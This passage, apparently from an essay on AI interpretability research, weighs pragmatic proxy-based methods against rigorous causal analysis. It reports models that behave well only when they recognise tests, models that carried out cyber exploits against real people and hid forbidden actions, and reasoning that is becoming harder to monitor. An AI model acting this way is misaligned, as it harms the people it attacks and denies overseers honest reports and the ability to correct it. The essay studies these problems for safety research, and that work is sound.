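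Nanda's favourite example, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did suspiciously well on tests for misaligned behaviour, possibly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to 8 percent, according to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a LessWrong review of the pragmatic approach. They learned that the score of 0 was unreliable without needing a circuit or a complete list of features.

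A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the need to explain why Claude and other AI models have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

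Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed on new kinds of data. Méloux and colleagues sympathise with the pragmatic approach, but point out that a practical benchmark can also produce spurious results if nobody compares them with a null model. *Balancing rigor and utility* supports the change of direction but warns that a proxy can stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing. Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend trying to break one's own proxies, but the review objects that they don't say who should do this, when or how.

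In the Sonnet example, subtracting the vector may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. It may also have weakened something else, such as the model's caution, and so caused misbehaviour that would never occur in real use. Subtracting equally large vectors for unrelated concepts helps distinguish these explanations, and so does checking whether the model's other behaviour stays the same. These are causal tests, but they take far less work than reverse-engineering the model.

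The pragmatists have a good answer to the example of the failed probes. A test on new data exposed the failure, and nobody had to settle what the features really were. To check an alarm, researchers can often collect more varied data and see whether it still works, as the developers of the Gemini probes did. Joshi and colleagues' requirement is too strong if it means that every rival account of the internals must be ruled out before anyone can rely on a prediction.

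Their argument is much stronger where the real goal is rare or impossible to test. Nobody can collect thousands of examples of a highly capable model deceiving its developers in earnest, so any proxy has to stand in for cases that look different from it. The argument is also stronger for the investigations Lindsey describes. A "root cause" is a causal claim about a single incident, and an investigator who gets it wrong may approve a fix that leaves the real cause in place. Anthropic's new priorities therefore increase the need for well-tested causal claims, even though they reduce the need for complete diagrams of a model.

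An experiment could compare the two approaches. Researchers would train pairs of models that do equally well on a proxy task for different reasons. For example, one model might behave well in general, and the other only when it recognises a test. One group of investigators would spend a fixed budget on more proxy tasks, and another would spend the same budget on ruling out rival explanations. Both groups would then predict how each model behaves in situations neither had seen. If the second group predicted better, that would support Joshi and colleagues. If the groups did equally well, more proxy tasks would be the better choice whenever they are cheaper to run. The models would need to acquire their habits through ordinary training as far as possible, because the result might otherwise hold only for habits planted on purpose.
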